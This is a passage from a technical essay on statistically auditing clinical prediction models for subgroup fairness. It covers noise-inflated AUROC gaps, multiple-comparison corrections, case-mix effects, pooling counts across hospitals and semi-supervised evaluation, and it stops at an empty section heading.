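Noise normally inflates the estimated gap between the best and worst cells, even when the cells truly differ. The highest estimate in an audit is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best cell, which is right on average. The expected highest estimate therefore can't be below the true maximum, and with any noise it is normally above it. Likewise, the expected lowest estimate is normally below the true minimum. The gap is still a popular summary, and *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026) uses the AUROC gap between groups as its main measure of disparity.

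Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six such summaries, including the difference and the ratio between the best and worst groups. They divided 5,000 simulated people into between 5 and 150 groups, and all six summaries overstated the true disparity. For one of them, the variance between groups, the size of the error is known exactly, which gives a correction that William Cochran first published in 1954:

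true variance between cells ≈ variance of the estimates − average squared standard error

If subtracting the squared standard error from the variance of the estimates gives a negative number, the auditor reports zero. In the example of 32 identical cells, the estimates have an expected variance of 0.0655², and the subtraction leaves zero, which is the true variance between the cells.

*An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.683 and 0.694 for five racial and ethnic groups of 1,966 to 41,364 patients. These five values have a variance of about 0.00002. Under the Hanley–McNeil formula, their average squared standard error is at least 0.00006, whatever share of the patients were readmitted. The AUROCs vary less than noise alone would typically make them vary, so the corrected estimate of the variance between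 groups is zero.

Putting an interval around the corrected figure is harder because the ordinary bootstrap adds noise. Each resample varies around the estimates, which already vary around the truth, so the resampled values contain roughly twice the original error variance. Lum and colleagues therefore use a double correction, subtracting about twice as much within each resample. In a simulation with 100 groups of equal size and no true disparity, none of the 1,000 bootstrap intervals included the true variance of zero, with or without the single correction. With the double correction, 99.7% did. When the groups did differ, the intervals included the true variance 15% of the time without correction, 68% with the single correction and 95% with the double correction.

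In real census records, the uncorrected intervals showed clear disparities in sensitivity between racial groups and between age groups, but the double-corrected intervals included zero. Lum and colleagues tested proportions such as accuracy and sensitivity. The same reasoning should hold for AUROC with DeLong's variance, but they didn't test this in their simulations.

An interval can also show that a small estimated spread across groups doesn't rule out a large one. Iscoe, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the potential impact of AI on urinary tract infection diagnosis*, report a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.039 for their model's accuracy across intersectional groups. The 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.36, so the data are compatible with anything from no variation to a standard deviation that is 36% of the mean accuracy.

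These corrections apply to the spread as a whole. An auditor who singles out the worst cell has a related problem, because chance helped make that cell look the worst. Researchers who search trial data for the patients a treatment affects most face the same problem. In simulations in *Interpretable subgroup identification across survival and generalized-linear outcomes* (2026), the uncorrected effect in the selected subgroup was 10% to 110% too large. Lower confidence limits meant to hold 95% of the time held in only 14% to 89% of cases. After a correction for the selection, the bias ranged from −3% to +33%, and the limits held in 83% to 97% of cases.

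The simplest way to remove the selection bias is to choose the worst-performing group using half the patients and measure its performance on the other half. In the running example, this raises the standard error from 0.066 to 0.093. Shrinkage, which pulls noisy estimates towards values predicted from other groups, uses all the data but requires assumptions about how the groups are related.

### Comparing two groups directly

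To test whether two groups have different AUROCs, an auditor divides the difference by its standard error:

z = (A₁ − A₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

A z beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The formula requires that no patient is in both groups. Many statistical packages offer a DeLong test for comparing two models on the same patients. That test includes a covariance term, which is zero here because the groups share no patients.

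Two cells can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap, so checking for overlap is not a substitute for testing the difference. If both cells have the same standard error, the difference is significant once it exceeds about 2.8 times that standard error, but the intervals overlap until it reaches 3.9 times. In the running example, any gap between 0.18 and 0.26 would be significant despite the overlap.

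The test is valid for two cells chosen in advance. If it is used to compare the best and worst of the 32 identical cells, a gap of 0.27 gives a z of 2.9 and a p-value of about 0.003, which looks like strong evidence of a disparity that doesn't exist.

Thirty-two cells form 496 pairs, so most audits compare each cell with a single reference group. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compares each subgroup with all the patients outside it. The *meval* toolbox uses only patients who differ on every attribute that defines the cell, so it would compare women under 25 with men aged 25 or over. This avoids comparing young women with a group made up largely of other women, but a difference could come from age, sex or both. It also discards many patients. For Black women over 70, the comparison group would contain only 9 of the 32 cells, or about 28% of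 patients if the cells were equally large. Using everyone outside the cell seems the better default when cells are small.

### Allowing for many comparisons

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 32 tests, a p-value must be below 0.05/32, or about 0.0016, which corresponds to a z of about 3.16. This keeps the chance of one or more false alarms across the audit to at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. The Holm–Bonferroni method gives the same guarantee with slightly more power. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/32, the next with 0.05/31 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

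The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged cells. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times 0.05/32, and flags that cell and every cell ranked before it. The standard guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively related.

Suppose the five smallest p-values in an audit of 32 cells are 0.0004, 0.0019, 0.0040, 0.0060 and 0.0300. Bonferroni and Holm–Bonferroni flag only the first cell. Benjamini–Hochberg flags the first four, because the fourth p-value is below its limit of 4 × 0.05/32, or 0.00625. The false discovery rate is a sensible standard if flagging a cell leads only to further investigation, but the stricter guarantee of Bonferroni or Holm–Bonferroni is preferable if it leads a hospital to withdraw a model or announce a disparity.

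Either way, the correction reduces power. For the 300-patient cell, a Bonferroni correction for 32 tests raises the gap needed for 80% power from 0.18 to about 0.26. Auditors should therefore fix a short list of cells before anyone looks at the results. *meval* warns that seeing the results first and then testing the groups that look worst amounts to forming the hypothesis from the data.

### Testing for any variation at all

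An auditor can also begin with one question about the whole table: do the cells vary more than noise would make them? Cochran's Q answers it with a single test. It measures each estimate's distance from their weighted average in standard errors, squares the distances and adds them up:

Q = Σₖ (Aₖ − Ā)² / SEₖ²

If all K cells have the same true AUROC, Q approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. For 32 cells, Q must exceed 45 to be significant at the 5% level. With the running example's standard error, Q exceeds 45 when the standard deviation of the 32 estimates is above 0.079, compared with the 0.066 expected from noise alone.

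The Q test covers all cells at once, so it needs no multiple-comparison correction, but its power is limited. It has an 80% chance of detecting variation across cells when their true AUROCs have a standard deviation of 0.06, which would put most of them between 0.68 and 0.92. If the standard deviation is 0.03, the chance falls to about 20%. Q also becomes unreliable in very small cells, because a cell that scores high by luck gets a small estimated standard error and therefore too much weight.

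A permutation test uses shuffling instead of the chi-squared approximation. It keeps each patient's score and outcome together but reassigns the cell labels at random, then recomputes every cell's AUROC and records the gap or variance between cells. After thousands of repeats, the p-value is roughly the share of shuffles whose gap or variance is at least as large as the real one. Noise inflates the best-to-worst gap in the shuffled data too, so the test needs no separate correction for it.

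*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), an audit procedure tested on synthetic patients, shuffles group labels separately among people with and without the outcome. Each group therefore keeps its own number of events, which largely determines the noise. The procedure uses 5,000 shuffles. With only 200, the smallest possible p-value would be about 0.005, too large to pass a Bonferroni limit for 32 cells.

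Shuffling assumes that patients with the same outcome are interchangeable across groups, which is stricter than assuming that the groups have equal AUROCs. For example, older patients may get higher scores than younger ones whether or not they die, yet the model may rank patients equally well within each age band. Shuffling then mixes old and young patients in each cell, so the shuffled cells' AUROCs can be more or less noisy than the real ones. *meval* reduces this problem by dividing each difference by its standard error, recalculated after every shuffle. In large samples, this makes the shuffling test a valid test of equal AUROCs even when the score distributions differ.

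### What FairLogue found in All of Us

In *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases using Fairlogue*, Souligne and Subbian (2026) replicated two published models on data from All of Us, an American research programme that recruits people from groups underrepresented in medical research. They audited the models by race, gender and the two combined, using their FairLogue software, which compares error and selection rates, not subgroup AUROCs.

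The first task was to predict bleeding within 90 days of taking an SSRI, a common type of antidepressant. Of the 12,850 participants, 667 had a bleeding event. The second task was to predict stroke within two years in 11,160 people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The model was developed on 8,777 people from six states and tested on 2,383 people from five other states, 353 of whom had a stroke.

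Intersectional gaps were larger than single-attribute gaps. For the stroke model they were:

| Largest gap between groups | Race | Gender | Race and gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged as high risk | 0.131 | 0.015 | 0.138 |
| False positive rate | 0.101 | 0.013 | 0.103 |
| Sensitivity | 0.018 | 0.032 | 0.094 |

When an audit keeps every cell, the gap in sensitivity between the best and worst cells must be at least as large as the gap between the races or between the genders. This is because the sensitivity for a larger group, such as Black patients, is a weighted average of the sensitivities for Black women and Black men, so it must lie between them. The sensitivity gap of 0.094 is also about as large as noise alone would produce. If strokes were equally common in all four cells, each of the two smaller cells would contain about 50 to 65 of them, and the typical gap with no true disparity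 would be around 0.10.

Souligne and Subbian then compared the disparities with those that appear when patients are assigned to groups at random. They used the method from *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction* (Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson, 2022). It estimates each group's error rates, adjusted for other patient characteristics, and summarizes the differences between groups by their average, maximum and variance. It then shuffles the group labels many times and recalculates the summaries. The u-value is the share of shuffles in which the real disparity exceeds the shuffled one by more than a chosen tolerance, here 0.10.

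For the stroke model, all u-values were close to zero. For the bleeding model, they were zero for false positives, but the average disparity in false negatives had u-values between 0.14 and 0.315. Souligne and Subbian conclude that most disparities were comparable to those expected if group membership were randomized.

That conclusion is weaker than it sounds because Wastvedt and colleagues designed the test to start from the assumption that the model is unfair. Only a low u-value, such as one below 0.05, counts as evidence that the disparity is within the tolerance, and the bleeding model's values of 0.14 to 0.315 do not meet that standard. A u-value of zero is not always informative either. Shuffled disparities cannot be negative, so whenever the measured disparity is 0.10 or less, the u-value is zero no matter how few patients there are. If the true difference between two groups were 0.15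 and its standard error 0.10, about 30% of samples would give a u-value of zero.

In an earlier application, the u-values were close to zero despite a large raw gap. Souligne and Subbian (2026), in *FairLogue*, audited a model that predicts glaucoma surgery, using data from 3,880 All of Us participants. The model caught 78% of the white women who had surgery but only 45% of the white men. The test set held 238 white women and 247 white men. If about 45 in each group had surgery, the difference is more than three standard errors, so sampling noise is an unlikely explanation, even allowing for the six possible pairs of groups.

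The two results measure different things, because the u-value uses adjusted error rates derived from a statistical model of the outcome. Souligne and Subbian warn that u-values move towards zero when group membership is only weakly related to the outcome, and that low values in that case are not evidence of fairness. An auditor who wants to know whether an observed gap is due to chance should test that gap directly.

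### Why a non-significant gap does not show equal performance

A test can fail to find a gap because there is none or because there are too few patients to detect it. In Roy and colleagues' synthetic data, error rates differed by 0.113 between age groups on average, and the difference was not significant for any of 16 diseases. But they calculated that the test could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.33, so they rightly do not conclude that there is no age gap.

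*Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) audits software that helps decide whether an insurer will approve a treatment. It accepts a finding of no meaningful disparity only if the test had at least 80% power to detect a gap of a size the auditors set. Otherwise, it calls the result inconclusive.

Showing that performance is similar requires an equivalence test. The auditor sets the largest acceptable difference and checks whether the whole confidence interval for the difference falls within that limit. By convention this is a 90% interval, which corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level. In the running example, the interval extends 0.11 on either side of the estimate, so the test could not show equivalence within 0.05 even if the estimated difference were zero. To have an 80% chance of showing equivalence when there is no true difference,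 the cell would need about 4,500 patients and 250 deaths, assuming a much larger comparison group. That is slightly more than it would need to detect a true gap of 0.05.

### When a real gap comes from case mix

Even a real gap in AUROC does not show that the model serves one group worse, because AUROC also depends on case mix, the spread of patient characteristics and risk within the group. Patients with very different risks are easier to rank than patients with similar risks.

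Take two groups of 1,000 patients and a model that gives every patient the correct risk of death:

| Group | Risk | Patients | Deaths | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 500 | 25 | 475 |
| A | 35% | 500 | 175 | 325 |
| B | 15% | 500 | 75 | 425 |
| B | 25% | 500 | 125 | 375 |

Each group has 200 deaths. In group A, the patient who died had the higher score in 175 × 475 of the 160,000 pairs and the lower score in 25 × 325 pairs. The rest are ties, and counting each as half gives an AUROC of 0.73. The same calculation for group B gives 0.58.

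The model makes no error in either group, and no other ranking based on the same information could do better in group B, so retraining it to close the gap would be pointless. Without new information about group B, the only way to close the gap would be to make the model worse for group A. Testing more patients would only make the estimate of the gap more precise.

An auditor can estimate how much of a gap case mix explains by calculating the AUROC that the group's predicted risks would produce if they were all correct. Each patient counts as an event with weight p, the predicted risk, and as a non-event with weight 1 − p. For any pair of different patients i and j:

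expected AUROC = Σ pᵢ(1 − pⱼ) × [ 1 if pᵢ > pⱼ ; ½ if equal ; 0 otherwise ] / Σ pᵢ(1 − pⱼ)

For groups A and B, this gives 0.73 and 0.58, so case mix accounts for the whole gap. If the measured AUROC in group B were 0.50 instead, the shortfall of 0.08 would point to a fault in the predictions. The calculation uses no outcomes, so it is much less noisy than the measured AUROC in a small cell. But it assumes that the predicted risks are right, which we can rarely confirm in a small cell.

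A model can also have equal AUROCs across groups and still treat them unequally. In one of *meval*'s case studies, a model judged whether chest X-rays from 1,757 patients showed any abnormality. Its AUROC did not differ significantly between racial groups, but its specificity did. The model ranked patients about equally well within each group, but its scores were higher in some groups than in others, so the same threshold produced different error rates.

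For these reasons, an AUROC comparison needs other measures beside it. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends reporting AUROC with a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit, and a plot of predicted risks for patients with and without the outcome, which shows case mix directly. THIS Institute's *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* proposes comparing the clinical value each group gets from the model, which is closer to what an audit is meant to protect.

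### Ranking within a group and across groups

A subgroup AUROC measures only how well the model ranks patients within that group. Rankings across groups also matter when a hospital applies one threshold to everyone or gives a limited number of places to the patients with the highest scores. The cross-group AUROC, or xAUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient from one group who had the event gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient from another group who did not.

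In the example above, patients who died in group A outrank survivors in group B 87.5% of the time, because group A's 35% risk is higher than both risks in group B. Patients who died in group B outrank survivors in group A only 59.4% of the time. Every risk estimate is correct, even though the difference looks like bias against group B. The difference comes from case mix, which affects cross-group figures as well as within-group ones.

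The overall AUROC combines all these comparisons:

overall AUROC = Σ (share of events in group g) × (share of non-events in group h) × xAUC(g, h)

The sum covers every combination of g and h, including the within-group case where g = h. Groups A and B have equal numbers of events and non-events, so the overall AUROC is the plain average of 0.734, 0.578, 0.875 and 0.594, which is 0.70. The average of the two within-group AUROCs is 0.66. With 32 cells of equal size and equal event rate, only 1 in 32 pairs falls within a cell, so the overall AUROC almost entirely measures ranking across cells.

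Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, construct an extreme case in which a score ranks patients perfectly within each of K equal groups but places everyone in one group above everyone in the next, regardless of outcome. The overall AUROC is then 1/2 + 1/(2K), which is 0.625 for four groups and 0.52 for 32. The overall AUROC can also be higher than the AUROC within each group, as with the earlier model that scored patients only by age band.

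The same effect can mislead someone choosing between two models. Movahhedrad and colleagues compared 35 methods for estimating how uncertain a language model's answers are. In 66 comparisons, one method beat another within each of four tasks but lost to it overall when the tasks were mixed in certain proportions. Two risk models could likewise swap ranks at a hospital with a different mix of patients, even if neither model's performance changed within any group.

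With many groups, the table of xAUC values becomes hard to read, since 32 cells produce 1,024 of them. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, propose one number per group. Their group-level AUC, or gAUC, uses every pair in which at least one of the two patients belongs to the group. They applied it to PREVENT, the American Heart Association's equations for cardiovascular risk, in a test set of 166,088 people, of whom 2,934 developed disease caused by narrowed arteries:

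| Group | Within-group AUROC | gAUC |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.772 | 0.790 |
| White | 0.773 | 0.789 |
| Asian | 0.785 | 0.710 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.781 | 0.710 |
| Not Hispanic or Latino | 0.777 | 0.785 |
| Public insurance | 0.676 | 0.825 |

The within-group figures for race and ethnicity are nearly equal, but the gAUC is clearly lower for Asian and for Hispanic or Latino people. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a disparity that within-group figures hide. Their second analysis makes that interpretation doubtful because its group-level results are reversed. It uses the concordance index, a version of AUROC that accounts for when each event happened. The group-level score is 0.840 for Asian people, 0.765 for Black people and 0.767 for white people, and it falls to 0.630 for people with public insurance. Differences in follow-up time between groups might contribute, since the concordance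 index uses only pairs in which the second person was followed past the first person's event. Until the conflict is explained, neither analysis is good evidence that PREVENT ranks any of these groups unfairly.

The gAUC does not solve the problem of small cells either. In the test set of 9,600, the gAUC for a cell with 17 deaths would use about 299,000 pairs, compared with 4,811 for the cell's own AUROC. If the cell resembles the rest of the test set, the standard error falls by about half, but only because almost half of those pairs compare the cell's survivors with patients who died in other cells. The estimate of how well the model ranks the cell's own deaths still depends on 17 people. Wang and colleagues caution that a small group's gAUC estimate is highly uncertain even when the whole sample is large.

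## Adding real patients: more sites, targeted recruitment and unlabelled records

For the cell of 300 patients and 17 deaths, an auditor needs about 2,030 patients, roughly seven times as many, to narrow the interval from 0.26 to 0.10. A hospital that took three years to see 300 would need about 20 years to see that many, and would probably replace the model before then. Other hospitals may already have treated such patients, and researchers can recruit or sample them deliberately. For outcomes that take work to establish, a hospital may also hold many usable records that nobody has reviewed.

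### Sharing counts instead of records

Collecting confidential records in one place takes a data-sharing process that *Distributed non-disclosive validation of predictive models by a modified ROC-GLM* calls administratively challenging and time-consuming. Hospitals can avoid it because the AUROC depends only on how many events and non-events received each score. In the method that Cormode and Markov (2022) describe in *Federated Calibration and Evaluation of Binary Classifiers*, each site divides the scores into agreed bands and counts the events and non-events in each band. A coordinator adds up the counts. With mᵢ events and nᵢ non-events in band i, numbered from the lowest scores upwards,

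AUROC = (1 / mn) × Σᵢ mᵢ × (n₁ + … + nᵢ₋₁ + ½nᵢ)

Each event outranks all the non-events in lower bands and ties with those in its own. Suppose two hospitals send these counts for the same cell:

| Predicted risk | A: died | A: survived | B: died | B: survived | Total died | Total survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 1 | 70 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 80 |
| 5–15% | 2 | 25 | 4 | 40 | 6 | 65 |
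| 15–40% | 1 | 5 | 8 | 40 | 9 | 45 |
| Over 40% | 0 | 0 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 10 |

The totals give 1 × 40 + 6 × 112.5 + 9 × 167.5 + 8 × 195 = 3,782.5 correctly ranked pairs out of 4,800, so the pooled AUROC is 0.79. Four bands are too coarse for a real audit, because patients in the same band count as tied even when their exact scores differ. Depending on how those pairs rank, the exact AUROC could be from 0.69 to 0.89. Cormode and Markov show that when scores are spread fairly smoothly, doubling the number of bands cuts this error to about a quarter, and that 100 bands or fewer give very accurate results. How the patients are distributed among the sites makes no difference.

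Narrow bands create a privacy problem in a small cell because almost every death is the only one in its band, so the counts amount to a list of individual scores. Encryption can hide each site's contribution. In *Enabling Privacy-preserving Model Evaluation in Federated Learning via Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2024), each site encrypts its counts of true and false positives at every threshold, and the aggregator works on the encrypted counts. *Privacy-preserving AUC computation in distributed machine learning with PHT-meDIC* presents a cryptographic method that computes the exact AUROC.

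Differential privacy instead adds random noise, so that the result barely depends on any one patient. Cormode and Markov get good accuracy this way with more than 10,000 participants, but the noise distorts small cells far more. At the setting they use, it changes each count by roughly 1, while 17 deaths split into 20 bands average less than 1 per band. Encryption is therefore the better choice for small cells.

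Most of the remaining work is getting hospitals to agree to run the same version of the model at the same point in a patient's stay, and to define the outcome and the cell the same way.

### Why the pooled AUROC differs from the average

In the example, the AUROC is 0.74 at hospital A and 0.72 at hospital B, but 0.79 when the two are pooled. Half of the 4,800 pairs compare a patient who died at one hospital with a survivor at the other, and the model ranks 85% of those correctly. Hospital B has sicker patients who die more often, so the patients who died there tend to score well above A's survivors. The pooled AUROC could instead fall below both hospitals' own figures if B's laboratory equipment or coding habits raised all its patients' scores without any difference in risk.

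As with patient groups, the pooled AUROC is the right figure if hospitals share a threshold or a limited number of places. If each hospital ranks only its own patients, cross-hospital pairs are irrelevant, and each site can send just its counts of correctly ranked pairs and total pairs. For A and B, that gives (297.5 + 1,440) / (400 + 2,000), or 0.72.

Averaging the sites' AUROCs works poorly in rare cells because many sites have no usable estimate. *Development and internal validation of a clinical prediction model for serious complications* assessed a surgical risk model centre by centre, and only 7 of 11 centres had the required minimum of 50 patients. A much larger share of sites would fall short in a rare cell. A hospital with no deaths in the cell has no AUROC to average, but its survivors still add information to a pooled count.

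### How differences between hospitals widen the interval

Pooling seven hospitals with 300 patients each gives the auditor 2,100 patients and 119 deaths. By the formulas for a single population, that is enough for an interval 0.10 wide. But the model may really work better at some hospitals than at others, and those formulas ignore this. Random-effects meta-analysis allows for it. *External validation, update and development of prediction models for pre-eclampsia* sets out the usual model:

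yₖ ~ Normal(μₖ, σₖ²)  and  μₖ ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

Here yₖ is the logit of the AUROC measured at hospital k, μₖ is its true value and σₖ is its standard error. The true values vary around an average μ with standard deviation τ. The analysis weights each hospital by 1/(σₖ² + τ²). With K hospitals of equal size, the standard error of the average is

√((σ² + τ²) / K)

In the running example, the standard error of 0.0655 becomes 0.41 on the logit scale. If the average AUROC is 0.80 and the auditor somehow knows τ, the seven hospitals give these results:

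| τ | Range of true AUROCs (95% of hospitals) | 95% interval for the average | 95% interval for a new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.75–0.84 | 0.75–0.84 |
| 0.3 | 0.69–0.88 | 0.73–0.85 | 0.67–0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.60–0.91 | 0.71–0.87 | 0.57–0.92 |

The last column gives a prediction interval for how well the model would work at a hospital that took no part in the study. With a τ of 0.3, the interval is 0.22 wide, only slightly narrower than the 0.26 that such a hospital could get from 300 patients of its own. More patients at the same seven hospitals would help only up to a point, because the standard error of the average can't fall below τ/√K. Recruiting patients at new hospitals therefore helps more than recruiting the same number at existing ones.

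*External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* gives the example of a model for diagnosing blood clots in the deep veins. Debray and colleagues tested it on 12 studies with 10,014 patients, of whom 1,897 had a clot. The average ratio of expected to observed cases was 1.02, with a 95% interval from 0.79 to 1.32. If all the patients had come from one uniform population, the interval with 1,897 cases would have been about 0.98 to 1.06.

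In practice τ is unknown and hard to estimate from small cells. With seven hospitals and a true τ of 0.3, Cochran's Q would detect the variation only about 22% of the time. The common DerSimonian–Laird estimate of τ, which *Prediction models for sepsis-associated acute kidney injury* uses, would be exactly zero about 31% of the time, and the analysis would then give the overconfident result in the first row of the table. The Hartung–Knapp method allows for some of this uncertainty and would typically widen the interval for the average from 0.73–0.85 to about 0.71–0.86. An auditor can also estimate τ from all patients at the same hospitals, assuming that performance varies between hospitals about as much in the cell as it does overall.

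### Sampling more patients from a rare cell

Oversampling a group doesn't bias that group's AUROC. If researchers recruit Black women over 70 at ten times their share of the population, but choose them at random from all such women, the scores of those who die and those who survive keep the same distributions. The overall AUROC changes because the mix of patients has changed. To recover the population's overall AUROC, the auditor must weight each group back to its real share.

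Sampling by outcome is also safe for the AUROC, which compares a random event with a random non-event and so doesn't depend on how common events are. This can save a lot of work when running the model is laborious, for example because someone must retrieve old scans. The 2,030 patients needed for an interval 0.10 wide include 112 who died. If the auditor keeps all 112 but only a random 224 of the survivors, the interval is 0.11 wide and there are only 336 patients to process. The auditor would need to weight the sampled patients to estimate calibration and other measures that depend on the event rate.

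Both arguments require random selection within each outcome class. Selection on severity breaks that condition. Consider a cell of 1,000 patients and a disease that only a scan can confirm, with a model that gives everyone the correct risk:

| Risk | Patients | With disease | Without disease | Share scanned | Scanned, with disease | Scanned, without disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 30 | 570 | 10% | 3 | 57 |
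| 20% | 300 | 60 | 240 | 50% | 30 | 120 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100% | 50 | 50 |

The true AUROC is 0.76. If researchers recruit only from a specialist clinic that sees the two higher-risk groups, the measured AUROC falls to 0.64 because the sample leaves out the easiest comparisons. If they instead pick obvious cases from the highest-risk group and healthy controls from the lowest, it rises to 1. Recruiting more patients in either of these ways would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

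Selection by diagnostic test is harder to notice because it happens in ordinary care. Doctors scan the patients they are worried about, as in the last three columns. An auditor who drops everyone without a scan gets an AUROC of 0.73. One who assumes everyone without a scan is healthy gets 0.89, since the missed cases are mostly patients with low scores. If doctors scan one group less readily than another, either shortcut can create a gap between groups that the model didn't cause.

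The standard correction is to weight each tested patient by the inverse of the probability of being tested, so that each scanned patient in the lowest-risk group counts ten times. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) gives two conditions for this. Every kind of patient must have some chance of being tested, and testing must be unrelated to the outcome once the analysis accounts for the recorded data. The second condition fails if a doctor orders a scan because a patient looks unwell but doesn't record that. Weighting also makes the estimate less precise, since in the example three patients would represent 30.

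### What recruitment for diversity has achieved

AI-READI, a project funded by the US National Institutes of Health, collects eye scans, heart recordings and glucose measurements for research on type 2 diabetes. University of Washington's *Flagship AI ready dataset released in type 2 diabetes study* described a plan to enrol 4,000 people, with 1,000 each from four racial and ethnic groups and equal numbers of men and women. The AI-READI Consortium's *Flagship Dataset of Type 2 Diabetes from the AI-READI Project* (2024) gives the numbers reached after the first year of collection:

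| Group | All participants | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| White | 305 | 40 |
| Black | 291 | 40 |
| Asian | 247 | 40 |
| Hispanic | 224 | 40 |
| Women | 605 | 80 |
| Men | 462 | 80 |
| Total | 1,067 | 160 |

This is much better balanced than most hospital data, but the intersectional groups are still small. The consortium publishes no counts for combinations of attributes, but if half of each ethnic group are women, the test set contains about 20 Black women. For an outcome that affects a quarter of them, an AUROC of 0.80 would have a confidence interval about 0.51 wide. An auditor of a model trained elsewhere could use all 1,067 participants, of whom perhaps 165 are Black women. About 22 of these women would have insulin-controlled diabetes, and a model that detects such patients would have an interval 0.23 wide at the same AUROC.

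A more basic obstacle is that the consortium, to protect privacy, removed sex, race and ethnicity from the individual records in this release and gives them only as totals. Although it recruited for balance on these attributes, a researcher with only this release can't identify which records belong to Black women.

The project has since grown to 2,280 participants, according to dkNET's *Bridge2AI AI-READI Year 3 Data Release Now Available*. Its goal of ethnic balance seems to have weakened. *A Manual of Procedures for the Generation of the AI-Ready and Exploratory Atlas for Diabetes Insights* keeps the planned total of 4,000, but the commitment is only to encourage enrolment from several racial and ethnic groups.

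All of Us, the source of the stroke and bleeding data in the FairLogue audits, is far larger. It had 627,584 participants in May 2025, according to *Gender, Sexual Orientation, and Intersectionality in Oral Health Care*, and more than 75% met the programme's definition of underrepresented. This broad definition covers age, income, education and place of residence as well as race and sex. Far fewer participants have the particular data an audit needs. The three audits by Souligne and Subbian included between 3,880 and 12,850 people each.

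All of Us bars researchers from reporting results for subgroups of fewer than 20 people, as *Subtyping Social Determinants of Health in the "All of Us" Program* explains, so an auditor cannot report results for the smallest cells. *Access to oral health care and its social determinants across the lifespan* notes that the programme recruits through its website, healthcare providers and outreach events, without the statistical sampling frame of a national survey. The older Black women in the programme are volunteers, and if they are healthier or see a doctor more often than other women of the same age and race, the case mix differs and the AUROC may too.

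### Using patients whose outcomes are unknown

Hospitals record which patients die there, but other outcomes, such as depression or delirium, may appear only in free-text notes that a clinician has to read. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (Gao and Gronsbell, 2025) reports that labelling one discharge summary can take up to 10 minutes. A hospital may therefore have records for thousands of patients but known outcomes for only a few hundred. Semi-supervised evaluation uses the labelled and unlabelled records together.

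Prediction-powered inference is one version. Suppose an auditor wants to know how many patients in a cell had delirium:

1. A program reads the notes of 2,000 unreviewed patients in the cell and predicts that 10% had delirium.
2. A clinician reviews the notes of 100 other patients, chosen at random from the same cell, and finds delirium in 14%.
3. The program's prediction for those 100 patients is 9%, so it was 5 percentage points too low.
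4. Adding those 5 points to the 10% gives a corrected estimate of 15%.

In the general formula, a number λ sets how far to rely on the program:

estimate = λ × (average prediction, unreviewed) + average of (true outcome − λ × prediction, reviewed)

This estimate equals the clinician's 14% when λ is 0 and the 15% above when λ is 1. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the predictions are biased, and that a well-chosen λ never increases the variance.

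Zou and colleagues extend the method to the AUROC:

AUROC = A(reviewed, true outcomes) + ω × [ A(all patients, predicted) − A(reviewed, predicted) ]

In the two terms that use predicted outcomes, each patient counts as part event and part non-event, as in the earlier calculation for case mix. Suppose the AUROC among the reviewed patients is 0.78 with true outcomes and 0.84 with predicted outcomes. With predicted outcomes for all patients, it is 0.80, so the reviewed patients were evidently a little easier to rank than patients overall. If ω is 0.7, the corrected estimate is 0.78 + 0.7 × (0.80 − 0.84), or about 0.75.

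With the best ω, the method removes this share of the variance in large samples:

ρ² × N / (n + N)

Here n is the number of reviewed patients and N the number of unreviewed ones. ρ is the correlation, across patients, between each patient's influence on the AUROC calculated with true outcomes and the same influence calculated with predicted outcomes. In simulations with 1,000 reviewed patients, Zou and colleagues found that the intervals had close to their stated coverage, and that there was no gain for the AUROC when the predictions were unrelated to the outcome. Few small cells have close to 1,000 reviewed patients, so an auditor shouldn't assume the intervals work as well there.

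Zou and colleagues point out that the model under audit can itself supply the predicted outcomes. That is convenient, but it may gain very little. Their variance formula gives these results for the cell of 1,000 patients with risks of 5%, 20% and 50%, assuming calibrated predictions and unlimited unreviewed records:

| Source of the predicted outcomes | Variance removed | Reduction in interval width |
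|---|---|---|
| The audited model alone | 5% | 2% |
| Plus a note search that finds 60% of events and wrongly flags 10% of other patients | 20% | 10% |
| Plus a note search that finds 90% of events and wrongly flags 5% of other patients | 53% | 31% |

The gain comes mostly from information that the audited model doesn't have. An auditor should therefore look for evidence recorded after the prediction, such as discharge notes, prescriptions or later diagnoses. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas and software for calculating how many reviewed patients a study then needs. If the predictions carry no information, the study needs as many reviewed patients as an ordinary one.

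### An audit of depression in intensive-care records

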